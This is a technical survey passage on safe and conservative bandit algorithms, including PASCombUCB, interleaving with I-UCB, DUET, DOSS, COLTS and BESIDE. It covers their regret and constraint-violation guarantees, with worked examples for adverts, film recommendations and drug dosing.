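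Hou and colleagues suggest reducing the loss by playing some items more than once per phase. In the example with three adverts, PASCombUCB posts {A, B} and then {C}, and loses 1.25. It could instead post {A, B} and then {B, C}, since B and C have a combined upper bound of only 0.18. This gives at least as much data on every advert and reduces the loss to 0.85. They have not analysed this version and expect it to need a more delicate proof.

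The remaining factor of K comes from the number of rounds spent on safety checks. It is not yet clear whether a better algorithm or a better lower bound would remove it. Hou and colleagues say they could close part of the gap by allowing correlated rewards in the problems used for the lower bound.

### How small the failure probability can be

Reducing δ usually adds little regret, but the increase can be large if δ shrinks quickly as T grows. Hou and colleagues prove that if log(1/δ) grows at least as fast as T^p, for some p between 0 and 1, the regret of any algorithm is at least of order T^p. If δ shrinks exponentially in T, then p = 1 and the average regret per round does not approach zero.

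To see why, compare the real problem with one where the items of the best combination have slightly higher variances, so that the combination is unsafe. A safe algorithm may play the full combination only if the data make the unsafe version sufficiently unlikely. Each observation provides a limited amount of evidence, D, which measures how much the distribution of results differs between the two versions (their Kullback–Leibler divergence). If the items have the same D, the algorithm needs at least about

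ln(1/(2.4δ)) / D

observations of them in total. Until it has these, it has to play something else and loses reward in every round. The argument does not apply if the best combination is small enough to be safe without any data.

The table shows the number of observations for a run of a million rounds, with an invented value of D = 0.01.

| Failure probability δ | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 212 |
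| One in a million | 1,294 |
| 1/T², or one in a trillion | 2,676 |
| e^(−T/1000) | about 99,900 |

Reducing δ from 5 per cent to one in a trillion makes the check about 13 times as long, but it still takes up only a tiny share of the run. With δ = e^(−T/1000), the check needs about T/10 observations, so its share of the run doesn't shrink as the run gets longer.

As with the limit on realised costs, a user can turn a failure probability for each round into one for the whole run by dividing δ among the rounds. The table suggests that even the very small probabilities this requires are practical.

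### Simulations with ten items

Hou and colleagues tested PASCombUCB with δ = 0.05 on combinations of up to three items chosen from ten. There are 175 such combinations, made up of 10 single items, 45 pairs and 120 triples.

| Item | Mean reward | Variance in the first two experiments | Variance in the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
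| 4 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 to 10 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

CombUCB1 is a standard algorithm that selects the combination with the highest upper bound on reward and ignores risk. In an experiment with a risk budget of 0.751, PASCombUCB had similar regret to CombUCB1. Three items can never exceed this budget, because their combined variance is at most 0.75, so PASCombUCB never has to split a combination.

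With a budget of 0.6, the regret of PASCombUCB rose quickly at first and levelled off after about 400,000 rounds. The riskiest of the 175 combinations, {1, 2, 3}, has a variance of 0.52, so all of them are safe at this budget, and the regret came entirely from not having this information at the start.

Items 1 and 2 together contribute at most 0.5, so to certify {1, 2, 3} the algorithm only needs to show that the variance of item 3 is at most 0.1. Even this easy check takes about 50,000 observations of item 3 with the margin settings used above.

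The next experiment lowered the budget to 0.4, so that the most rewarding combination was unsafe.

| Combination | Expected reward | Total variance | Safe with a budget of 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 1.35 | 0.52 | No |
| {1, 3, 4} | 1.25 | 0.29 | Yes, and the best safe choice |

CombUCB1 broke the limit in almost every round because it settled on {1, 2, 3}. PASCombUCB met the safety requirement, but its total reward grew slowly for about the first 1.5 million rounds. By then it had certified {1, 3, 4}, and its reward grew faster.

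The split causes the low reward at the start. With a budget of 0.4 and an upper bound of 0.25 for every item, no two items fit in the same part. If the algorithm selects {1, 2, 3}, it takes three rounds to earn 1.35, or 0.45 per round, while the best safe combination would earn 1.25 per round.

The regret bounds are a poor guide to how long this lasts. The smallest distance to the limit in this experiment is 0.08, for the pair {1, 2}. Without their constants, the safety terms of the lower and upper bounds are about 4,700 and 42,000, far less than the reward lost over 1.5 million rounds.

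The third experiment gave every item a variance of 0.01 and varied the budget from 0.14 to 0.72, with two million rounds for each setting. Any three items have a combined variance of 0.03, so the distance g between their risk and the limit ranged from 0.11 to 0.69. The additional regret over CombUCB1 grew in proportion to 1/g², as the theory predicts. However, four of the ten budgets were below 0.25, where even a single untried item could in principle exceed the limit. The results for these four budgets support the predicted increase in regret, but the safety guarantee does not cover their first rounds.

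These results are much better suited to applications with frequent rounds. A large website that chooses adverts for each page view may go through 1.5 million rounds in a day, while an influencer who posts one list of adverts per day would need about 4,000 years to go through as many.

Prior knowledge can shorten the wait. Suppose the influencer knows that no advert has a click rate above 5 per cent. Each advert's yes-or-no result then has a variance of at most 0.0475, so up to eight untried adverts fit within a budget of 0.4. If the influencer posts at most three at a time, every combination is safe from the start.

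### Other limits on combinations

PASCombUCB requires a result for each item and assumes that a combination's risk is the sum of its items' risks. Without these conditions, the safety of a combination can be much harder to infer. *A Resilience Framework for Bi-Criteria Combinatorial Optimization with Bandit Feedback* (Aggarwal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies algorithms that observe only the total reward and total cost of a combination, without assuming that either is a sum over items. Part of a combination might then have a higher cost than the whole, so splitting a combination into smaller ones is no longer a safe way to explore.

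One method uses an existing optimisation algorithm that tolerates small errors in its inputs. Whenever the algorithm needs the value of a combination, the method plays that combination repeatedly and supplies the average. Some of these combinations may be unsafe, so the guarantee limits the total violation of the constraint rather than ruling violations out. Over T rounds, regret and total violation each grow no faster than T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Both are measured against relaxed targets because the underlying optimisation algorithms are only approximate. A total violation of that size may be acceptable when it means overspending a budget, but the guarantee does not ensure that any particular round is safe.

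Limits on the money actually spent raise a different problem, even if the total cost is the sum of the individual costs. *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits under Unstructured Context Evolution* (Poon, Dai and colleagues, 2025) considers a service that answers each query by calling one language model after another until the user is satisfied. Each user sets a budget for the query, and the cost of a call varies and is known only afterwards.

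The service adds items to its combination one at a time, so it can stop when the budget is nearly spent, while PASCombUCB selects a whole part before any results are available. But stopping early guarantees that the service stays within budget only if the highest possible cost of the next call is known. If 3 cents remain and a call usually costs 2 but can cost 5, the service can overspend even with an accurate estimate of the average cost.

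Some constraints set a minimum instead of a maximum. In *Contextual Combinatorial Multi-output GP Bandits with Group Constraints* (2021), items belong to groups, and the combined result of the selected items from each group has to reach a threshold in every round. If that result is a sum of non-negative contributions, adding an item never lowers it, so small combinations are the least likely to be safe. An algorithm therefore cannot start with them and work upwards as PASCombUCB does.

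A requirement can also compare an algorithm's results with those of a trusted policy. Hu and colleagues limit an algorithm's expected total loss relative to such a policy. Their guarantee doesn't restrict the variance of each combination, so an algorithm can meet it and still play combinations that exceed a risk budget.

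## Changing one item at a time in a trusted combination

PASCombUCB starts with small combinations and plays larger ones only after it has certified them. A company whose full list of recommendations already works well can start from that list instead. Katariya and colleagues propose interleaving, which puts one or a few new items in the trusted list and keeps the rest, so no user sees a wholly untested list.

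### Interleaving compared with A/B testing

Companies usually test a new list with an A/B test, which shows the whole new list to a small random fraction of users and the existing list to everyone else. Suppose a film site shows ten films to each of 10,000 visitors. An A/B test on 10 per cent of them shows ten new films to each of 1,000 visitors. Interleaving shows each of the 10,000 visitors one new film. Both methods show new films 10,000 times, so they collect the same amount of data.

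If all the new films are bad, the A/B test leaves 1,000 visitors with nothing worth watching, while interleaving gives every visitor one bad film in ten. Katariya and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Schnabel and colleagues, which found it better to mix a little exploration into every list than to make a few lists purely exploratory. Requiring a minimum running total of rewards would not prevent entirely bad lists, because an algorithm that is far enough above the minimum can show one and still meet the requirement.

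### The item-by-item requirement

Every combination has K items. There must be a one-to-one pairing between the items played and the baseline's items in which at least (1 − α)K of the items played have an expected reward at least as high as their partners'. With α = 1/K, at most one item may be worse than its partner. The algorithm must have a high probability of meeting this requirement in every round.

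### Which combinations allow swaps

Swapping an item is useful only if the result is still a permitted combination. Katariya and colleagues call an action set exchangeable if the items of any two permitted combinations can be paired one-to-one so that replacing any item of the first with its partner gives another permitted combination.

Matroids have this property. In a matroid, the permitted combinations to which no item can be added are called bases, and they all have the same size. If we remove an item from one basis, some item from any other basis can take its place. By a known theorem, we can choose these replacements without using any item twice.

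| Permitted combinations | Exchangeable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any ten films | Yes | Any film can replace any other |
| One film from each genre | Yes | Each film's partner is the film of the same genre |
| Cables that connect all sites without a loop | Yes | Removing a cable splits the network in two, and a cable from the other set can reconnect it |
| Routes through a road network | No | A street from another route may leave a gap |
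| Assignments of drivers to passengers | No | Changing one pair can give a driver two passengers |
| Two items with a total price of at most 6 | No | Going from prices {3, 3} to {1, 5} one item at a time can give {3, 5} |

In the 2019 published version, Katariya and colleagues also allow several swaps at once, which requires a stronger property: replacing any group of items with their partners must give a permitted combination. Lists of any ten films and lists with one film per genre have this property. Cable networks may lack it, because with four sites and a possible cable between every two, some pairs of networks have no pairing of their cables that allows every swap of one or two cables. *Contextual Conservative Interleaving Bandits* (Takemura, 2023) proved that the sets with the stronger property are exactly the bases of a known class of matroids, the strongly base-orderable ones.

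### How I-UCB works

The algorithm I-UCB (interleaving upper confidence bound) assumes that a combination's reward is the sum of its items' rewards, each between 0 and 1, and that it observes each item's reward. It starts with one observation of every item and then works in phases of K rounds.

1. It computes bounds on each item's expected reward. These are the item's average result plus and minus √(1.5 log T / s), where s is the number of times it has observed the item.
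2. It finds the optimistic set, which is the permitted combination with the highest total upper bound.
3. It finds an improved baseline. Each item of the original baseline counts at its expected reward if past use has revealed it, and at its upper bound otherwise. Every other item counts at its lower bound. The improved baseline is the permitted combination with the highest total.
4. It pairs the items of the improved baseline with those of the optimistic set and plays K combinations. Each one is the improved baseline with one item swapped for its partner.
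5. It updates its estimates and returns to step 1.

I-UCB can't play the whole optimistic set, as an ordinary algorithm would, because several items in that set may be bad. It also can't keep the original baseline forever, because K − 1 items of every list would then come from that baseline and the regret would grow in proportion to T.

### One phase with three items

Suppose a site shows three films at a time for 100,000 rounds. The original baseline is {A, B, C}, and the site's operator knows the expected reward of each of these films.

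| Film | Known reward | Times observed | Bounds on reward | Value in step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 6,908 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | 6,908 | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.35 | 6,908 | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.35 |
| D | – | 1,727 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.50 |
| E | – | 192 | 0.05 to 0.65 | 0.05 |
| F | – | 108 | 0 to 0.62 | 0 |

D, E and F have the highest upper bounds, so they form the optimistic set. The improved baseline is {A, B, D}, because the lower bound for D is above the reward of C. D is in both sets, so the algorithm pairs it with itself. It pairs A with E and B with F.

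| Round | Swap | Films shown | Lowest total reward consistent with the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (D is its own partner) | A, B, D | 1.50 |
| 2 | E replaces A | E, B, D | 1.00 |
| 3 | F replaces B | A, F, D | 1.05 |

The original baseline earns 1.35, so in the worst case a visitor loses 0.35 compared with it. A visitor who saw the optimistic set could lose 0.80, since that set's total might be only 0.55.

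All three lists meet the requirement. In the second round, for example, B is paired with itself, D is at least as good as C, and only E may be worse than its partner A.

The general proof uses the pairing between the improved baseline and the original one. The improved baseline has the highest total value, so none of its items can have a lower value than its partner, or swapping the two would raise the total. New items are valued at their lower bounds, so if the bounds hold, every item in the improved baseline is at least as good as its partner. Each play changes only one item in the improved baseline. For L items, Katariya and colleagues prove that the requirement holds in all T rounds with probability at least 1 − 2L/(KT).

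### The price of caution

In each phase, every item of the optimistic set appears once and every item of the improved baseline appears K − 1 times. If μ* is the expected reward of the best combination, the regret of a phase is

(μ* − reward of the optimistic set) + (K − 1)(μ* − reward of the improved baseline).

Suppose the true rewards of D, E and F are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.22, so that {A, B, D} is the best combination, with a reward of 1.60. The optimistic set earns 1.17, so the first term is 0.43. The second term is zero because the improved baseline is the best combination. Before D replaced C, the baseline earned 1.35, which added 2 × 0.25 = 0.50 to the regret of every phase.

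How long that extra loss lasts depends on how much better the new item is. If the bounds hold, D is certain to replace C after about 1,105 observations. This takes about 3,300 rounds if D appears only once per phase until then.

Katariya and colleagues prove that the total regret is at most of order

KL log T / Δ,

where Δ is the smallest difference in expected reward between an item in the best combination and a worse item outside it. Without the requirement, the bound is of order L log T / Δ. The extra factor of K arises because I-UCB needs K rounds to try the optimistic set, which an ordinary algorithm can try in one. If the requirement allows a fraction α of the items to be worse, and the action set permits group swaps, the extra factor falls to 1/α. It is only 2 if half the list may be exploratory.

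Simulations by Katariya and colleagues support this. With K² items to choose from, regret over 100,000 rounds grew roughly as K³ when the algorithm swapped one item at a time and as K² when it swapped half the combination at a time.

Takemura later showed that regret of this kind is unavoidable. If items have d features and m items per round may be worse than their partners, some problems have regret of at least order dK/(mΔ). The proof covers only cautious settings, such as lists of at least 13 items when m = 1. When m = 0, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, for the same reason as with unrelated arms.

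### Recommending films

Katariya and colleagues tested the algorithm on MovieLens, a public dataset with a million ratings from about 6,000 users. They took the 20 most popular films from each of ten genres and recommended ten films per round to a randomly drawn user. A film counted as attractive to users who had rated it. Over 500,000 rounds, they compared I-UCB with OMM (Optimistic Matroid Maximization), which plays the optimistic set directly.

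| | Any ten films | One film per genre |
|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | The 11th to 20th most attractive films | The second most attractive film in each genre |
| Rounds in which OMM broke the requirement | More than 16,000 (3 per cent) | More than 158,000 (32 per cent) |
| Rounds in which I-UCB broke it | None | None |

These counts use the strictest setting, in which only one film may be worse than its partner. OMM had the lowest regret in both problems. For lists of any ten films, I-UCB's regret was almost twice as high when it swapped one film at a time as when it swapped five, although the bounds allow a fivefold difference. When the algorithm was given the baseline films' rewards and swapped five at a time, its regret was close to OMM's.

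The baselines were already close to the best lists, so caution reduced the reward only slightly. All 200 films were popular in their genres, so the test does not show how users would react to a truly bad recommendation. A rating shows that someone probably watched a film, but not that they liked it.

### When the items change

I-UCB needs K rounds with the same items and the same baseline to complete a phase. On a news site, some articles may be gone before the phase ends. Takemura's algorithm GCW (greedy on confidence widths) therefore builds a single list in each round. It pairs the items of a safe list with those an ordinary bandit algorithm recommends and plays the most uncertain ones, making at most m swaps. It assumes rewards are linear in an item's features, so results for one article also help predict the rewards of later ones.

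Takemura compared GCW with I-UCB on book ratings, with lists of 30 books chosen from 7,068. Both algorithms could use up to ten places for exploration. GCW had lower regret over 1,000 rounds. I-UCB was unlikely to do well in this test because it learns about each book separately. The lists had only 30,000 places in total, about four per book, and I-UCB needs at least 11 observations of a book before its lower bound can rise above zero. A version of I-UCB that used the books' features had about the same regret as GCW but met the requirement less reliably.

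### What one bad item can do

The requirement does not limit how bad the swapped item can be. Takemura compares it with a requirement that the list's total reward stay above a fraction of the baseline's, and shows that neither implies the other. The following examples use three-item lists and a threshold of 80 per cent.

| Rewards in the baseline | Rewards in the list shown | At most one item worse? | At least 80 per cent of the total? |
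|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Yes | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | No | Yes |

In the first row, a single swap removes all the value. This can't happen if all the baseline items are reasonably good. If a baseline has ten items with rewards of at least 0.5 each, Takemura's condition implies that swapping one of them for a worse item keeps at least 78 per cent of the total reward.

Like other requirements based only on reward, this one does not limit harm. An advert that leads viewers to a fraudulent site can take the one free place in the list, and I-UCB favours items it has rarely shown. Suppose a film has no appeal, while ten others have expected rewards of at least 0.3. Over 500,000 rounds, I-UCB may show that film to about 219 visitors before the film's upper bound falls below 0.3. Showing a dull film this often is acceptable, but a fraudulent advert could be shown just as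 often and harm the people who see it.

I-UCB starts with one observation of every item but does not specify which lists provide these observations. If the film site showed the 190 untried films ten at a time, 19 visitors would see entirely untested lists. The site can avoid this by showing each visitor the original baseline with one film replaced by a new one. This takes 190 rounds, but every visitor still sees nine trusted films.

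Interleaving also relies on an item performing the same in any list. Katariya and colleagues note that clicks depend on an item's position and the other items shown. A good new film at the bottom of a strong list may get few clicks, and the algorithm would underestimate it.

### Protecting a baseline on average

For routes and other sets that are not exchangeable, an algorithm can switch between whole combinations instead. DUET (Doubling Under Empirical Tests), which Hu and colleagues introduced in October 2026, does this for any finite set of combinations. In each round it randomly plays either the baseline or a learning algorithm's choice, which makes it more like an A/B test with an adjustable split than like interleaving.

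The baseline is random and must include every item with at least some probability p > 0, so that baseline rounds provide data on every item. A fixed list of ten films does not meet this condition, but the film site could meet it by swapping one random film into its trusted list for each visitor, which gives p = 1/190. Hu and colleagues prove that the condition is needed in general. Without it, an algorithm that keeps its extra loss relative to the baseline to order log T may have regret of order T/log T against the best combination.

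DUET starts by giving the learner half of the rounds on average and sets a budget for the learner's regret. It estimates the losses of all combinations from the items it observes and applies two tests after each round.

- If the learner's estimated loss exceeds that of the best fixed combination by more than the budget, DUET doubles the budget and restarts the learner with a smaller share of the rounds.
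- Otherwise, if the baseline's estimated loss exceeds that of the same combination by more than four times the budget, DUET restarts the learner with twice its share, up to 100 per cent.

When the second test succeeds, the learner has outperformed the baseline by at least three times the budget on the estimated losses. This gain covers what DUET might lose by relying on the learner more. Hu and colleagues prove that the expected total loss exceeds the baseline's by at most

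2ℓ(3 + ⌈log₂(2KT/(ℓp))⌉),

where ℓ is the largest possible loss in one round, K is the size of the largest combination and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For the film site, with a loss of 1 for each film that does not attract the visitor, ℓ and K are both 10. Over 500,000 rounds with p = 1/190, the bound is 620.

That is very little for the site as a whole, but it would still allow 62 visitors to see ten worthless films each instead of the ten good ones the baseline would have shown them. More visitors could get such lists if DUET outperformed the baseline in other rounds. The bound is also an average over possible runs, so a single run can do worse.

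Hu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not imply the item-by-item one. In the first round, for example, the learner has no data and picks uniformly from all permitted combinations, so the first visitor has a 50 per cent chance of getting a completely random list. Once I-UCB has its initial observations, it would change only one film.

In return, DUET needs weaker assumptions about the losses than I-UCB, which assumes that each item's expected reward stays the same. DUET's expected regret against the best fixed combination is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, even if the losses change arbitrarily over time, as long as they don't depend on the current round's random choice.

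DUET also needs much more computation, because it updates a separate probability for every combination while it still uses the baseline. There are about 22 quadrillion ways to choose ten films from 200, so the method as described suits smaller problems, such as choosing among a few dozen routes.

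## Methods that allow a limited amount of violation

An algorithm that keeps every round within the cost limit needs a known safe action to start from, and it loses reward while it stays well below the limit. Some methods avoid both problems by allowing unsafe plays but limiting the total violation. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens when a cost exceeds the limit.

### When small violations are acceptable

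Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama (2024), in *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes*, describe a treatment in which drug 2 offsets the side effects of drug 1, so the doses must satisfy a₁x₁ − a₂x₂ ≤ 0. Giving neither drug is then a poor starting point, because it is exactly on the limit and leaves no safety gap. The regret bound of a method such as ROFUL is inversely proportional to that gap, so the bound gives no guarantee in this case. Bollini, Genalti and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Constrained Bandits*, note that regret bounds need not depend on this gap if the total violation may grow as √T.

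Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, argue that many limits are less strict in practice than on paper. A drop in a liver-function score slightly beyond the limit has almost the same effect on a patient as one just within it, and engineers usually choose parts with a margin of safety. A limit on expected harm also accepts some harm. If the limit on serious side effects is 30 per cent, a dose with a rate of 31 per cent harms, on average, one more patient in 100 than the limit allows.

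These arguments assume that harm grows gradually as the cost rises above the limit. They do not apply to a drone that crashes or a battery that catches fire, because later safe rounds cannot undo the damage.

### Measuring the total violation

Gangrade and colleagues add up only the amounts by which costs exceed the limit:

**total violation = Σ max(0, a·x_t − b).**

The total violation adds up the excess over the limit in each round, or the largest excess if there are several limits, so safe rounds do not offset unsafe ones. Suppose the limit is 0.3 and an algorithm alternates between treatments with costs of 0.1 and 0.5. The average cost is 0.3, but after 100 patients the total violation is 50 × 0.2 = 10.

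Gangrade and colleagues measure regret in the same way, as the sum of max(0, θ·x* − θ·x_t). In the three-drug trial at the start, each patient who received the unsafe drug C lowered the regret by 0.1. With the new definition, each such patient leaves the regret unchanged and adds 0.3 to the total violation.

The sum counts one violation of 1 the same as 100 violations of 0.01. Gangrade and colleagues can replace it with other penalties, as long as the penalty falls smoothly to zero at the limit. A fixed penalty for any violation, however small, does not qualify.

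### DOSS: optimism about both reward and cost

DOSS (Doubly-Optimistic Safe Selection) plays the action in the possibly safe set with the highest upper bound on reward. ROFUL selects an action in the same way but then scales it down until it is certified safe. DOSS plays the selected action at full size, so it needs no seed action and no way of scaling actions down.

Before DOSS has any data, every permitted action is possibly safe, and the longest ones have the highest upper bounds on reward. The first patient in a drug trial would therefore receive one of the largest permitted doses. DOSS always stays within limits the user already knows, such as a maximum dose from animal studies, but these limits are the only protection in the first rounds.

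If the confidence bounds hold, the chosen action's upper bound on reward is at least θ·x*, as with ROFUL, so its true reward falls short of θ·x* by at most 2w(x_t), where w is the margin. Its lower bound on cost is at most b, so its true cost exceeds b by at most 2w(x_t). The margins add up to order d√T, ignoring logarithms, so the regret and the total violation are at most of that order.

### Unsafe plays in a small trial

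Consider an invented trial with 10,000 patients and one drug. Both learners know that the reward equals the dose x. The expected cost is 0.5x, with a limit of 0.35, but the learners must estimate the factor 0.5 and know only that it is at most 1. The cautious learner gives the largest dose it can certify as safe, and the doubly optimistic learner gives the largest dose that could be safe. The calculation assumes exact estimates and uses λ = 1 and β = 2 throughout.

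| Available doses | Learner | Unsafe plays | Total violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 | Cautious | 0 | 0 | 396 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 | Doubly optimistic | 6,261 | 179 | 0 |
| Any dose from 0 to 1 | Cautious | 0 | 0 | about 830 |
| Any dose from 0 to 1 | Doubly optimistic | 10,000 | about 350 | 0 |

With four doses, the cautious learner gives a dose of 0.25 to 1,584 patients before it can certify 0.5, the best safe dose. The doubly optimistic learner gives the full dose to 177 patients and then 0.75 to another 6,084. Ruling out 0.75 takes so long because its cost of 0.375 is just above the limit.

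The total violation can understate the harm. If the cost is the probability of a serious side effect, the doubly optimistic learner causes about 805 more cases than giving everyone the best safe dose would. The total violation of 179 includes only the expected cases above the limit.

When doses are adjustable, the best safe dose is 0.7. The doubly optimistic learner exceeds it in every round, by smaller and smaller amounts, while the cautious learner approaches it from below. A method can therefore give every patient an unsafe dose even if its violation per round is small.

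### Why the regret of DOSS grows so slowly

In the small trial, the doubly optimistic learner has no regret because the rewards are known and always increase with the dose. Gangrade and colleagues prove that the regret of DOSS grows only as log²T even when the rewards are unknown, if all the limits are linear. The region of safe actions then has flat sides, and the highest reward is at a corner, where d of the limits hold with equality.

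One of their examples has the reward x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ and x₂ can be read as the doses of two drugs. The known rules are that no dose is negative, drug 1 cannot exceed a full dose, and the dose of drug 2 cannot exceed that of drug 1. An unknown safety limit also restricts drug 2 to half a dose. The best safe action is (1, 0.5), with a reward of 2.

DOSS always plays a corner of some region that is consistent with the data. The corner's position shifts with the estimates, but only six pairs of limits could define it. The proof shows that DOSS rarely chooses a wrong pair.

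Take the corner where drug 2 is at its safety limit and the two doses are equal. Its true position is (0.5, 0.5), with a reward of 1.5. Let ρ = 2w be the largest possible error for the chosen action. DOSS can then play at most (0.5 + ρ, 0.5 + ρ), which earns 1.5 + 3ρ. Because DOSS is optimistic, it only chooses actions whose true reward is at least 2 − ρ. Both conditions can hold only if

1.5 + 3ρ ≥ 2 − ρ, which means ρ ≥ 1/8.

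Every wrong pair has a threshold of this kind. Let Γ be the smallest of them. The squares of ρ sum to at most order d² log²T over the whole run, so DOSS chooses wrong pairs in at most order d² log²T/Γ² rounds. The regret from these rounds is at most order d² log²T/Γ.

In the remaining rounds, DOSS gives a full dose of drug 1 and the largest dose of drug 2 that the data have not ruled out. That dose is at least 0.5 if the confidence bounds hold, so these rounds add no regret. But it is usually above 0.5, so the total violation still grows as √T. The general proof also requires that any d limits that meet at the best action are independent, which rules out duplicate limits, for example.

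In 30 simulated runs of this example with 10,000 rounds each, DOSS had an average regret close to zero and a total violation of about 800. The cautious method Safe-LTS had a regret of about 3,000. Part of this difference comes from the units, because each unit of drug 2 adds 2 to the reward but only 1 to the cost. DOSS's violation was also not negligible, averaging 0.08 per round against a limit of 0.5.

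The violations become smaller over time. If the user ignores any excess up to ε, the remaining violation is at most of order d² log²T/ε. This bound holds for every ε at once, so DOSS does not need the tolerance as an input. In the simulations, violations above 0.05 had almost stopped after about 5,000 rounds.

### Limits on what any algorithm can achieve

No algorithm can keep both regret and violation to log²T in every problem with continuous actions. Gangrade and colleagues prove this with a single drug whose dose x lies between 0 and 1. The reward is x, and the cost may be at most 1/4. The cost is either (1 − κ)x/2 or (1 + κ)x/2 for some small κ.

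A dose of 0.5 or less loses at least κ/2 in reward if the drug is the less toxic one, and a dose of 0.5 or more exceeds the limit by at least κ/4 if it is the more toxic one. So every dose is wrong in one of the two cases, and the algorithm needs about 1/κ² rounds to tell them apart. If κ = 1/√T, the run is too short for this. The lost reward or the excess over the limit is then of order 1/√T per round in at least one case, so either the regret or the total violation is of order √T.

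In this problem, giving no drug loses at least 0.4 per round and a full dose exceeds the limit by at least 1/8, so both alternatives are easy to reject. The only difficulty is finding the best dose exactly. An algorithm can still keep either regret or violation small. Cautious methods have no violation and regret of order √T, while DOSS has regret of order log²T and violation of order √T.

With a finite list of actions, the algorithm does not have to find an exact position. Define the gap of a wrong action as the larger of two amounts, its shortfall from the best safe reward and its excess over the limit, and let Δ be the smallest such gap. The regret and violation of DOSS are both at most of order d² log²T/Δ.

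For unrelated arms, the doubly optimistic algorithm that Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama introduced in 2022 reduces both regret and violation to order log T. Chen (2024), in *Constrained learning in the bandit setting*, reports lower bounds with the same dependence on T and the gaps. Gangrade and colleagues use unrelated arms to prove a similar limit for linear problems. If an algorithm keeps regret and violation below order T^(1−c) in every problem, for some c between 0 and 1, then in some problems at least one of the two is of order log T/Γ. An algorithm that works well on all problems must therefore make a logarithmic number of mistakes on some of them, even when the arms are clearly different.

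### COLTS: random estimates and a linear program

DOSS is hard to compute because it has to search over every cost vector consistent with the data. A common approximation solves (2d)^(m+1) simpler problems per round, where d is the number of dimensions and m is the number of unknown limits. That is 16 problems for two drugs (d = 2) and one limit, but about 3.6 trillion for nine dimensions and nine limits.

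COLTS, by Gangrade and Saligrama, replaces this search with randomness. In each round, it takes the following steps.

1. It estimates the reward vector and all the cost vectors by least squares.
2. It draws one random vector ζ and computes the shift βV^(−1/2)ζ, which tends to be larger in poorly explored directions.
3. It adds the shift to the reward estimate and subtracts it from every cost estimate.
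4. It finds the action with the highest reward under these altered estimates.

If the known limits are linear, step 4 is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Cautious methods instead require â·x + w(x) ≤ b, and the square root in w(x) makes this constraint nonlinear, so the problem takes longer to solve.

Using the same ζ for all the estimates is important. The method works well if x* often appears both safe and at least as good as it really is. A draw of ζ that points far enough in the right direction achieves this for the reward and all the limits at once. Suppose such a draw has probability 1/4. With separate random vectors for the reward and nine limits, all ten would succeed together only about once in a million rounds. Separate draws perform better than this suggests, because other actions can also be useful, but in the paper's experiments their success rate still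 fell as the number of limits grew.

The action from step 4 may be unsafe, and there may be no action that meets all the altered limits. The three variants of COLTS handle these problems differently. In the table, g is an action's safety gap and h is how much lower its reward is than that of x*. The bounds leave out logarithms.

| Variant | Requirement | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
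| S-COLTS | A known safe action with g > 0 | (1 + h/g) · d^(3/2)√T | 0 |
| E-COLTS | Some action with g > 0, which need not be known | (1 + h/g) · d^(3/2)√T for the best such action, plus a term of order 1/g⁴ | d^(3/2)√T |
| R-COLTS | At least one safe action exists | d^(3/2)√T | d^(3/2)√T |

S-COLTS scales the action back towards the known safe action, as ROFUL does. If the safe action's safety gap is unknown, S-COLTS first plays that action repeatedly to estimate the gap. E-COLTS adds rounds of forced exploration. R-COLTS makes several draws in each round and uses the one whose linear program predicts the highest reward. With the constants from the proof and δ = 0.05, R-COLTS makes about 70 draws in round 1,000.

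Gangrade and Saligrama tested the variants on a problem with nine dimensions and nine unknown limits, in 100 runs of 50,000 rounds. S-COLTS had slightly lower regret than Safe-LTS and was about 5.2 times as fast, taking 18.7 minutes for all the runs on a laptop, compared with 96.7 minutes for Safe-LTS. Neither method broke a limit in any run.

R-COLTS with a single draw per round had a median regret of about 600. Its total violation was roughly 3,300, an average excess of 0.066 per round. That is about a quarter of the limit of 0.27, which is hard to call small. One or two additional draws lowered the regret considerably and raised the violation slightly. All these tests used much less randomness than the regret proofs require, though the safety guarantee of S-COLTS does not depend on the amount of randomness.

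### Finding a safe action first

Another option is to accept violations only until the algorithm finds a safe action. *Feasible Action Search for Bandit Linear Programs via Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade et al., 2025) does this with an algorithm called FAST. If M is the largest safety gap of any action, FAST finds an action with a gap close to M in order d³/M² rounds, with a total violation of order d³/M. A cautious algorithm can then use this action as its seed, so the total violation no longer grows with T. FAST can also detect that no safe action exists.

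These methods suit long runs in which early violations do limited harm. Finding a safe action takes many plays when even the safest one is close to the limit. *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) shows that this is partly unavoidable. Its lower bound implies that, in some problems with K unrelated arms, any reliable test of whether a safe arm exists needs at least order K/M² plays on average, where M is the safest arm's distance from the limit.

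### BESIDE: identifying the best safe action

Sometimes only the final choice matters, for example when engineers test designs in a simulator before they build one. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem when the reward and the safety measure are both linear. Its algorithm, BESIDE (Best Safe Arm Identification), tests actions from one list and recommends a candidate from another. With probability at least 1 − δ, the recommended candidate's reward is at most ε below that of the best safe candidate, and it exceeds the safety limit by at most ε.

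BESIDE may test any action on the first list, safe or unsafe, any number of times, and neither regret nor violations during testing count. In a trial with patients, it could therefore give toxic doses repeatedly. Users can avoid this by listing only test actions they already know to be safe. Because costs are linear, results from these actions can still be enough to judge riskier candidates, as long as the test actions cover all the relevant directions.

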